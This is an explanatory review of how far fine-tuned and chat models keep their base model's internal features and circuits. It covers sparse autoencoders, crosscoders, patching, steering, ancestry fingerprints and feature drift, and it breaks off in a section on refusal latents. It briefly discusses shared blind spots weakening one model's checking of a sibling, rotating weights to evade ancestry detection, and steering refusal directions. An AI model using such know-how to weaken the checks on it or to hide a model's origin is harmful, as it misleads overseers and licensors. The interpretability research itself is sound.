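# How far fine-tuned and chat models keep the features and circuits of their base model

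## Base models, their descendants, and how researchers read their internals

A large language model is usually trained in two phases. In the first, called pretraining, a network with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of general text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In the second phase, called fine-tuning, developers keep adjusting the same weights on a smaller, more selective set of data to produce a model people can use, such as a chat model or a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. A descendant is any model made by further training of a given base, and two descendants of the same base are siblings.

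Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a fine-tuned model may keep much of what the base represents and computes internally. How much it keeps affects whether findings about the base model's internals also hold for the chat model that people talk to. Also, if two models fine-tuned from the same base keep the same internals, they may fail on the same inputs, which is a problem when developers use one to check the other.

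### From a base model to its descendants

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training of an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, went through three stages after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example prompts with written answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. The team used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When the rewards are "verifiable", a program assigns them, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. The team also used the same base model to make Olmo 3 Instruct, which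 gives short answers without visible working, and a set of RL-Zero models, which went straight to reinforcement learning.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, about 47 of 56 days of training went on the base model and about nine on everything after it. Those nine days include repeated runs to choose settings, so the fine-tuning that produced the released weights probably took less time. Such a short second phase makes it plausible that most of the base model survives, but doesn't prove it, because a small change in weights can redirect a large computation. The two phases also overlap in content, because late in base training the Olmo team added 100 billion tokens of selected data that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A researcher who finds a feature for dialogue in such a base model therefore cannot assume that it came from ordinary web text.

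Distillation is another route. It is supervised fine-tuning on text written by a different, usually stronger, model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a 2026 review, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The model produced self-checking answers, but they were hard to read and mixed languages, so the company added supervised data to fix these faults in DeepSeek-R1. It then fine-tuned smaller models on R1's outputs, which took two to three passes over 800,000 samples, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of these models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, started from Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B. It is therefore a sibling of every chat model built on Llama-3.1-8B, even though its answers imitate R1. The 70-billion-parameter version started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already a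 chat model, so a family can include several generations.

Some newer training recipes branch a model into specialists and then combine them into one model. One way to combine them is on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates an answer, a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists this way. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), all the specialists branch from the same student, so the teachers and the student they train descend from the same model. The final model recovers 97.0 per cent of the average gain of six of the specialists.

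Openly released models have far more descendants than any one laboratory makes. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*; Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000. Constellation Research, quoting the Hugging Face report, says about 180 to 210 new repositories are added each day. Many of these are probably not descendants in the strict sense, since derived models, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines them, include quantised copies, which store the existing weights at lower precision and need no further training. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 derivatives of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, and found that only five of its eighteen direct offspring were fine-tuned.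 They also compared the tags and descriptions of models across the site and found that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, but this comparison did not cover the models' internals.

Some researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input) in plain words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such an explainer typically starts as a copy of the model it will explain, and that this usually works better than starting from a different model. The copy presumably does better because it shares the original's internals, but for the same reason it may also fail to represent whatever the original fails to represent.

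### The residual stream, features and superposition

Nearly all of these models are transformers. At every token position a transformer carries a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, known as the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Both take the vector as input and add their output to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer k computes

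h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

The vector at any layer is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added, and researchers can split that sum into the contributions of individual components. Fine-tuning changes the weights in the attention and MLP components, and therefore what they add, but normally leaves the width of the stream unchanged. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so two models trained from separate random starts can represent the same information along different axes. A descendant starts with its base model's axes, so it is reasonable to compare their vectors directly.

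In most of this research, a feature is a direction in activation space that represents something, such as a topic, a language or a judgment that a statement is false. If φ is the direction, the projection φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation h. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the associated behaviour, since an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. There is real support for the hypothesis that directions are the right unit, but there are known exceptions. Some concepts lie along curved surfaces, and some computations combine features in ways that no sum of directions captures.

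A space of n dimensions can hold at most n perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use this to represent more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between features. That would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons respond to unrelated things even though there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

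### Sparse autoencoders and their quality measures

If features outnumber dimensions, a researcher cannot find them by looking at one coordinate at a time. The most common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for Google's Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million entries. They trained nearly all of these on the base models, adding a few for one chat version. With E and D for the encoder and decoder matrices and b and c for constant offsets, an SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

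f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation, x̂ its reconstruction, and f a list of non-negative strengths, most of them zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. Lieberum and colleagues use the word "latent" to keep what the SAE learned apart from the features that the model is supposed to contain, since the two need not coincide. The function σ sets weak responses to zero. In their version it leaves a response unchanged above a learned threshold and removes it below. Training minimises

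loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active latents multiplied by λ. Earlier SAEs instead penalized the latents' total activation (an L1 penalty), because a count provides almost no useful gradient for training. But the L1 penalty also shrinks latents that should be strongly active.

A toy case with two dimensions and three latents shows how this works. Let the latent directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), let the encoder use the same directions, set the offsets to zero and the threshold to 4.5. For the activation x = (3, 4.2) the three responses are:

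- d₁·x = 3
- d₂·x = 4.2
- d₃·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 5.16

Only the last passes the threshold, so f = (0, 0, 5.16) and the reconstruction is 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.096, 4.128). The squared error is 0.096² + 0.072² = 0.0144. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.0144 + 0.05 = 0.0644. Using d₁ and d₂ together would reproduce x exactly, but the loss would rise to 0.10 because two latents are active. If λ were below 0.0144, using d₁ and d₂ would give the lower loss. The latents an SAE uses to represent an activation therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ, and that choice may be part of the reason a latent seems to appear in one model and not in another.

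Three numbers commonly describe how good an SAE is. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, which is 1 in the toy case; lower values make for simpler descriptions. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. This treats all errors of equal size alike, whether or not they matter to the model. The third measure tests for that. It puts the reconstruction back into the running model in place of the real activation and records the cross-entropy loss, the model's error at predicting the next token:

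cross-entropy loss recovered = (loss with activation zeroed − loss with SAE) / (loss with activation zeroed − clean loss)

Suppose the clean loss is 2.0, zeroing the activation raises it to 12.0, and replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction gives 2.3. The score is 9.7/10, or 97 per cent, even though a rise of 0.3 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token has dropped by about a quarter on (geometric) average. The score makes SAEs look best on the residual stream, where zeroing the activation wrecks the model and makes the denominator large. Lieberum and colleagues instead report the increase in loss as their main measure, and add that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

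SAEs also underlie much of model diffing, the study of how two related models differ internally. Some of this work uses a form of SAE called a crosscoder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* as a way to learn one dictionary for two models at once.

### Circuits, activation patching and steering

While features describe what a model represents at one point, a circuit is the set of components, and connections between them, that carries out a given task. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, an early attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds a trace of B. At the second B, a later head attends to that position and raises the probability of C. A circuit is always a partial account of a model's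 behaviour. It typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, according to Barez and colleagues, and other components may do the same work in unusual cases.

Activation patching tests whether a component matters by replacing its activation during a run and measuring the change in the output. For example, a researcher might give a model a prompt asking for the city of the Eiffel Tower and score how strongly it favours "Paris" over "Rome". If the score falls from 4 to 1 when the researcher replaces one layer's activation with that layer's activation from a prompt about the Colosseum, the layer's effect is 3. The replacement can also come from another model, such as when an attention head's activation in the base model is inserted into the same head of the chat version. Small effects are harder to interpret than large ones because models often have redundant pathways, and a second component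 can compensate for the one replaced.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction v to its activations h as it runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to subtract the average activation on one kind of prompt from the average on another. Doing this with prompts a model refuses and prompts it answers gives a direction that strongly raises or lowers its tendency to refuse. Successful steering is good evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the model does without steering, since the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use. A direction that works on one task or model may fail on another.

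### The argument from shared internals to shared blind spots

Researchers can use these tools to state, and partly test, the argument that models descended from the same base model share failures because of that common origin. A blind spot is a class of inputs on which a model errs without representing that it may be wrong.

1. The features of a base model persist in its descendants.
2. Its circuits persist as well.
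3. Fine-tuning mostly strengthens or redirects what already exists, and adds little that is new.
4. A descendant's errors arise from the features and circuits that persist.

Conclusion: siblings share blind spots.

The claim about where errors come from matters most. Even if a chat model kept nearly everything from its base, its fine-tuning data could still cause errors that models fine-tuned from the same base on other data would not share. Redirection is also ambiguous, because two descendants can keep an identical feature for doubt but connect it to different behaviour, so that one admits ignorance where the other guesses. If two models make the same error but one represents internally that its answer is doubtful, they do not share a blind spot.

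Shared errors would not be enough to confirm the argument either. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Llama models have different bases but were trained on the same 800,000 samples, so they could have picked up the same mistakes from their teacher. Models with no common ancestor may also converge on similar representations, though Barez and colleagues judge the evidence for this to be fragile. If the argument is right, models from the same base should fail together more often than unrelated models of similar ability, and the extra shared failures should trace back to internals they inherited from the base.

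## What it means for a feature or a circuit to persist

The claim that a base model's feature persists after fine-tuning might mean any of four things, and a feature can persist in one sense but not another.

### Four senses of persistence

- The same direction represents the concept in both models. To test this, researchers find the direction separately in each model, for instance by subtracting average activations, and take the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine of 1 means that the directions coincide, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.
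- The same inputs activate the feature. The test is to run both models on the same text, record how strongly the feature is active at each token, and correlate the two sets of values.
- The feature has the same effect downstream. Researchers steer along the feature, or remove it, in both models and compare how the outputs change.
- The same components compute the feature. Researchers disable or patch each attention head and MLP in turn, and check whether the components that matter in one model matter as much in the other.

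A circuit can also persist to different degrees. A fine-tuned model might still have an induction circuit, for example, but use different heads for its two steps. An account of the algorithm based on the base model would still be right, but its list of heads would be out of date.

Lindsey and colleagues treat a feature as the same in two models if it is active on the same data, even if its direction differs. They used a crosscoder with a million latents to compare the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. The two directions were closely aligned for almost all the latents that the models shared, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. The team suspects that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way in these cases, but did not investigate further. A crosscoder computes a single activation from both models together,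 so the method assumes that a shared feature is active on the same inputs in both and cannot test whether it is.

The same direction can also have different effects in the base and fine-tuned models. This seems true of a direction linked to backtracking, which makes a reasoning model, but not the base model, reconsider its answer.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose someone takes a trained transformer and rotates its residual stream, so that every activation h becomes Qh. Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that preserves all lengths and angles. A simplified layer adds W_out σ(W_in h) to the stream, where σ is a nonlinear function. Replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. The layer now computes

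Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ Q h) = Q W_out σ(W_in h)

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The nonlinear function receives exactly what it received before, and the layer adds a rotated copy of its old output. As *ARO* (2026) notes, the same rotation has to apply to the input embeddings, every layer and the output weights. The model's outputs then stay exactly as they were.

The rescaling step between layers doesn't interfere with rotation in most current models. It divides each activation by its size, which a rotation doesn't change, and its learned scaling factors can be merged into the neighbouring weights. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to run rotated language models at low numerical precision. Some older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average coordinate. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out one direction in the space, so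 an arbitrary rotation no longer works.

In the rotated network, every feature responds to the same inputs, has the same effect and comes from the same components, but its direction has changed. With a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a feature's old and new directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. An SAE or steering vector from the original network would therefore fail on the rotated copy. A cosine near zero is evidence that a concept has disappeared only if the two models use the same axes.

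Suppose instead that fine-tuning leaves every direction in place but changes how later weights use them. Let u be a direction for "this answer is doubtful", and let the output weights make "I'm not sure" more likely when u·h is large. If fine-tuning reverses the sign of those weights, a large u·h makes the phrase less likely, even though the feature still has the same direction, the same inputs and the same components computing it.

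*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) gives an example from a transformer with about 104,000 parameters, which processes sequences of brackets and outputs, among other things, their nesting depth. McCann averaged the output weights for depths 0 and 1, for depths 2 and 3, and so on, and left everything else unchanged. The internal activations stayed identical, but the outputs no longer distinguished the two depths in each pair. The divergence between the model's probabilities and the right answers rose from 0.00023 to 0.226, a factor of 977. A test of residual-stream activations alone, even with a perfect SAE, would have found no difference between the original and edited models.

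### Universality in independently trained models

Persistence means that a feature or circuit remains as the same set of weights is trained further. Universality is the tendency of models trained from separate random starts to learn similar concepts. If universality is strong, finding the same concepts in two models fine-tuned from the same base is weak evidence that they inherited those concepts from it.

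McCann tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small open model, which differ in their random starting weights. An SAE trained on one version failed on the others, with negative explained variance from the third layer onward. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that brings one model's activations as close as possible to another's. After this rotation, the same SAE reached an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99. The rotations looked statistically like random ones. In a post of 31 May 2026 on the discussion site LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann concluded that independently trained models learn the same features, differing only by an unknown random rotation.

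The other tests support a weaker conclusion:

- Good reconstruction is a low bar. In the bracket models, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a high score mostly shows that the two clouds of activations have the same overall shape.
- Latents only partly respond to the same inputs. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a latent's activations in two models was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it.
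- Unrotated steering vectors don't transfer. They changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from. McCann describes this as inverted transfer, but the measure records only the size of a change, so it shows disruption rather than a reversed effect. That rotating the vectors would fix the problem is still a prediction.
- Components match only moderately. In the bracket models, the effects of disabling each component correlated at 0.52 to 0.69 between versions, even though the outputs were almost identical.

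Before any rotation, the SAE directions of two Pythia models matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in most layers. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders agree while the encoders are rotated. But the decoder's directions lie in the same activation space, so a random rotation should scramble them too. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match to a given direction would have a cosine below about 0.2. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same initial values and kept some of them. The claim that the rotation is random is provisional until someone explains the match and repeats the work on models larger than 70 million parameters.

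In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted an affine map, h′ ≈ Ah + b, from one model's residual stream to another's. Unlike a rotation, an affine map can stretch some directions and shrink others, and can connect models of different widths. A direction d in the first model becomes Ad in the second. Initialising a larger model's SAE with weights transferred from a smaller model's SAE cut the compute needed to train it by up to 50 per cent. Probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and steering vectors also worked well after transfer, which is better evidence for a shared effect than reconstruction is. Features for meaning and features for the structure of text transferred noticeably differently, so a single figure for how universal features are would hide this variation. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on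 the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts can share as few as 30 per cent of their features, so matching individual latents is also unreliable.

A descendant shares its base model's axes, so researchers can compare the two without fitting a map, provided that training hasn't moved the axes much. McCann's results suggest that this condition is worth checking. In one Pythia run, an SAE transferred between the checkpoint at step 3,000 and the final one at step 143,000 failed, with an explained variance of −0.86. Applying a fitted rotation raised it to 0.73. The size of that rotation implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between each axis and its rotated counterpart. This result comes from one layer of one run, and McCann considers it the most doubtful in the work. The checkpoints were also 98 per cent of pretraining apart,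 which is much more training than a typical fine-tuning run.

### Recognising a model's ancestry

Developers who release a model under a licence may want to know whether someone else's model descends from it. Methods for detecting this are called fingerprints, and they provide a broad test of how much descendants inherit.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on activations from layer 18 of Llama-2-7b to separate true answers from false ones. Without retraining, the classifier was about 80 per cent accurate on fine-tuned versions of that model but about 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing, on unrelated models such as Mistral-7b. This is direct evidence that the fine-tuned versions share coordinates with the base model, because the classifier depends on particular axes.

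A developer can hide a model's ancestry from such a classifier by rotating its axes. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a rotated model gives the same outputs, and notes that the change can generally escape detection. REEF itself therefore uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't depend on the axes. Each model processes the same n texts, giving a matrix X with one row of activations per text. The matrix K = XXᵀ then records how similar the model's activations are for every pair of texts. If L is the matching table for the second model and H is a matrix that subtracts averages,

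CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH))

A rotation changes X to XQ but leaves K = XXᵀ unchanged, since QQᵀ = I. CKA thus measures whether the same texts have similar representations in both models, regardless of the directions each model uses.

Other fingerprints compare models by different properties. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the refusal direction, and Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, use the models' outputs. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared several methods on 56 models from seven families. These included their own method, TrFP, which records how much each layer changes the activation, and the cosine similarity between the models' weights.

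| Measure | Related models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, in Zhang and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| CKA, in Tang and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Cosine between weights, in Tang and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Layer-by-layer change (TrFP), in Tang and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Cosine between refusal directions, fine-tunes and adapters, in Xu and Sheng | 0.68 to 0.96 | below 0.01 on average |
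| Output similarity, in Wu and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The two CKA results for unrelated models conflict sharply. In the newer test, CKA with a threshold of 0.5 rejected none of the unrelated pairs. Tang and colleagues traced part of the problem to a statistical bias. With 200 texts and 8,192 dimensions, two sets of random numbers score 0.976, because each text's similarity to itself dominates the similarity tables. A corrected formula lowers that score to 0.001. But even with the correction, seven unrelated base models had similarities of 0.61 to 0.80. When the team replaced the models' trained weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training seems to make unrelated models more alike. One small Qwen3 base model was slightly closer to a Qwen2.5 model, which the team counts as unrelated, than to its own instruction-tuned version. The bias doesn't explain why Zhang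 and colleagues found such low scores for unrelated models, since it would have raised their scores too.

Measures that depend on the axes separate families much more clearly. Unrelated chat models refuse many of the same requests, but their refusal directions are almost perpendicular, roughly as we would expect from the rotation thought experiment. Using the refusal fingerprint, Xu and Sheng identified the right family for all 76 derivatives they tested.

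Weight comparisons are less reliable after heavy further training. Zhang and colleagues found a weight cosine of only 0.025 between Llama-2-7b and WizardMath, a descendant trained on another 1.8 billion tokens. But a second measure, which used combinations of weights from the last two layers, gave 0.9994 for the same pair. The low cosine may come from misaligned lists of weights rather than a real change in the model. CKA was still 0.996 between Llama-2-7b and Llemma, a descendant trained on another 700 billion tokens, about a third as many as Llama-2 was pretrained on.

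Output similarity is a poor guide to ancestry because shared training data can make models' outputs at least as similar as a common ancestor does. Wu and colleagues found that models trained independently on identical data had an output similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. After they corrected for vocabulary, the figures were 0.35 and 0.33.

### What similarity to the parent implies for siblings

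Most of these studies compare a descendant with its parent, while the argument about shared blind spots concerns siblings. Suppose that a feature's direction in each of two siblings has a cosine of 0.9 with its direction in the parent. Let p be the parent's direction, with length 1, and let c = 0.9. The siblings' directions, also with length 1, are

a = cp + √(1 − c²) u

b = cp + √(1 − c²) v

where u and v are the directions in which each sibling has moved away from the parent. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular to p. Multiplying out gives

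a·b = c² + (1 − c²)(u·v) = 0.81 + 0.19 (u·v)

If the siblings moved in opposite directions, u·v is −1 and their cosine is 2c² − 1 = 0.62. If their changes are unrelated, u·v is close to 0 in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the cosine is about 0.81. If they moved in the same direction, the cosine is 1. Siblings are more similar to each other than to their parent whenever u·v exceeds c/(1 + c), or about 0.47 here, which could happen if their developers fine-tuned them on similar data.

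The similarity between siblings falls quickly as each moves further from the parent. If each has a cosine of c = 0.7 with the parent, their cosine with each other is 0.49 when their changes are unrelated and −0.02 when their changes are opposite.

When the siblings have different cosines with the parent, c₁ and c₂, unrelated changes give a sibling cosine of c₁c₂. Xu and Sheng's refusal directions for derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough check. The cosines with the parent were 0.961 for a model trained with an adapter (a small set of added weights), 0.730 for a fine-tuned model and 0.779 for a merge, which combines the weights of several models. Assuming that the parent and sibling comparisons used the same derivatives, the results are:

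| Pair | Expected if changes are unrelated | Measured | Implied u·v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter and fine-tune | 0.702 | 0.688 | −0.07 |
| Adapter and merge | 0.749 | 0.726 | −0.13 |
| Fine-tune and merge | 0.569 | 0.775 | 0.48 |

The adapter model's changes look almost unrelated to the others'. The fine-tune and the merge changed partly in the same direction, so they are much more alike than they would be from inheritance alone.

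DeepSeek's distilled Llama model was less similar to these three, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.63. Xu and Sheng attribute this to distillation, which they say transfers knowledge without preserving the original weights. But this model started from the weights of the Llama base model, whereas Xu and Sheng assign the others to the family of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned. The lower similarity may therefore partly reflect a more distant common ancestor.

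## Whether a dictionary trained on the base model describes its chat version

A fingerprint sums up the similarity of two models in one number, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a more detailed comparison because its dictionary contains thousands of separate directions. Researchers can train an SAE on a base model, run it unchanged on the chat model's activations, and measure how well it reconstructs them. If it does nearly as well as an SAE trained on the chat model, they say the base dictionary transfers.

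### The first transfer tests

In July 2024, four interpretability researchers published the experiment that later work on transfer builds on. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of Mistral-7B, an open base model, and another on a middle layer of its chat version. Both SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on general text, so even the chat SAE learned how the chat model processes ordinary documents rather than conversations. The researchers then ran each SAE on both models.

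| SAE trained on | Run on | Latents active per token | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |

Zeroing the layer's activation raises the chat model's loss to 10.37, so the base SAE's score on the chat model is

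(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 / 8.67 = 98.85 per cent

By this measure the base SAE is almost as good as the chat SAE, which scores 99.01 per cent. By explained variance it is clearly worse, at 60.9 per cent against 69.2. Both can be true because only some of an SAE's errors affect the model's prediction of the next token. Suppose that only 60 per cent of the variation in a model's activations affected its predictions. An SAE that captured exactly that part would explain 60 per cent of the variance and recover all of the loss.

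The two measures also disagree less than they seem to. A difference of 0.02 in the loss barely changes a ratio whose denominator is 8.67. If we compare errors instead, the base SAE's squared error on the chat model is 26 per cent larger than the chat SAE's, and the loss it adds is 16 to 25 per cent larger, depending on which rounded figures we use. The base SAE also has about 25 more latents active per token, which usually makes reconstruction easier.

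Transfer in the other direction was worse. The chat SAE explained just 52.6 per cent of the variance in the base model, though we might expect it to describe that model well if fine-tuning only added features. Some of the shortfall may come from latents that responded too weakly to register, since only 72 were active per token.

The table leaves out activations with extremely large norms, which occurred on about 0.2 per cent of tokens in both Mistral models, mostly line breaks and the marker that opens each text. Including them raised the base SAE's mean squared error on the chat model from 1,327 to 724,350, although it still recovered 98.38 per cent of the loss. After further training on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch, the base SAE explained 65.4 per cent of the variance with the extreme activations included. The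 chat SAE explained 69.4 per cent. The base SAE was therefore a good starting point for describing the chat model, though these scores don't measure how many of its latents kept their meaning during the extra training.

The team also ran both SAEs on the chat model's answers to about 50 instructions. The base SAE again nearly matched the chat SAE, recovering 97.42 per cent of the loss against the chat SAE's 97.67 per cent. But the chat model predicts its own answers with a loss of only 0.16, and the base SAE raised this to 0.49 and the chat SAE to 0.46, roughly three times as much. Neither SAE therefore describes the chat model well on the kind of text it was fine-tuned to write. Matching the chat SAE is also a fairly easy test, because that SAE was trained on general text and neither SAE had much chance to learn features specific to conversation.

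### Where transfer fails

The result held for a small Qwen model but not for the first version of Google's Gemma 2B. That Gemma model's base and chat weights differ much more than usual, which the team thought explained the failure.

A later course project found the same contrast in models fine-tuned for narrower tasks. For Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics, the average cosine similarity between its activations and the base model's was 0.96, and the base SAE's explained variance fell only from 0.68 to 0.58. For the chat version of Gemma 2B, further trained on Python code, the average cosine similarity to the base model's activations was 0.67, and the base SAE's explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27, which means the reconstruction error was more than eleven times the variance of the activations.

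The researchers then tested whether individual latents were active on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning, which is the second sense of persistence. For a sample of about 1,000 latents, the average correlation was 0.96 in the Mistral pair and 0.39 in the Gemma pair. About a tenth of the Gemma latents still had correlations above 0.8, although the researchers warn that this could be noise.

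When a dictionary fails to transfer, the base model's features may have moved to other directions rather than disappeared. Fitting a rotation between the two Gemma models, as McCann did for Pythia, would help distinguish lost features from moved ones.

Google researchers repeated the comparison on the newer Gemma 2 9B when they released their large set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They had the chat model write 1,024 answers and ran both the base and chat SAEs on them. The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger. This comparison used the rise in loss itself rather than a ratio, so a large denominator can't explain why the gap in loss was smaller.

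The researchers guessed that fine-tuning mostly reweights the base model's features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. A base SAE would miss the new features, which would lower its explained variance but barely change the loss. That seems plausible, but a feature can be important even if it has little effect on average loss. For example, a feature that matters only when a user asks for something dangerous would hardly change the average over ordinary conversations. Crosscoders are a more direct way to look for chat-specific features.

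### Feature drift

In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues tested transfer on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). They studied three layers of each model, at about 35, 55 and 75 per cent of its depth. They used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest responses and set the rest to zero. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, of which 100 could be active on a token, and was trained on the base model's activations for 2 billion tokens of general text.

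Earlier tests had mostly compared base and chat SAEs on the same text. Galichin and colleagues changed the text and the model separately:

- Switching from general text to chat conversations, still in the base model, cost about 5 per cent of the fit.
- Switching from the base model to the chat model, on the same conversations, cost another 2 to 3 per cent.
- Compared with SAEs trained on the chat models and chat conversations, the base SAEs were about 9 per cent worse.

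The total loss of fit was therefore 7 to 9 per cent, depending on the comparison, and most of it came from the change of text rather than from fine-tuning. For the Qwen models, fit fell very little at either step. The team attributes this to the many conversations in Qwen's base training, which would mean that less of the material was new to the base SAEs. The 9 per cent figure may be too low, because the chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens and would probably have improved with more.

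Two things could explain why a base SAE still works on a chat model. The activations may have hardly changed, which was the original explanation, or they may have changed in ways the same directions can still describe. Galichin and colleagues call the second possibility feature drift, in which existing features become active in different contexts or at different strengths, without requiring new directions.

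To test this, they ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of general text and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. Depending on the layer, these were about 13 to 17 per cent of tokens in the median model. They then computed an explained ratio:

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖², using averages over tokens

A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. The results were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE captures at least some of what is different about the chat model. However, this test is easy to pass. For two activations of length 1 and cosine 0.9, the squared distance is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and it is larger for every other token in the sample. Any SAE whose squared error is less than a fifth of the activation's squared length will therefore score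 below 1.

The second measure, the intersection ratio, compares which latents are active in the two models on the same token:

intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in either model

If latents A, B, C and D are active in the base model and C, D, E and F in the chat model, the models share two of the six latents, so the ratio is 2/6, or 0.33. Galichin and colleagues found ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, a ratio of 0.1 means they share about 18, and a ratio of 0.5 means they share about 67. So on these tokens, the base dictionary's latents activate quite differently in the chat model.

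Some of that difference may come from the SAE rather than from fine-tuning. A TopK SAE keeps only the 100 strongest latents, so a small change in the activation can replace one latent with another of nearly equal strength. The study has no baseline for this, such as the overlap after adding random noise as large as the change from fine-tuning. The ratios also cover only tokens that the team selected because the two models differed on them. On the other 83 to 87 per cent of tokens, the two models probably activate the same latents much more often.

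### The refusal case

Galichin and colleagues then studied refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that fine-tuning clearly introduces, since base models generally don't refuse. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they measured how much more active each latent of the base SAE was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They did this separately in the base and chat models and listed the 64 latents with the largest difference in each.

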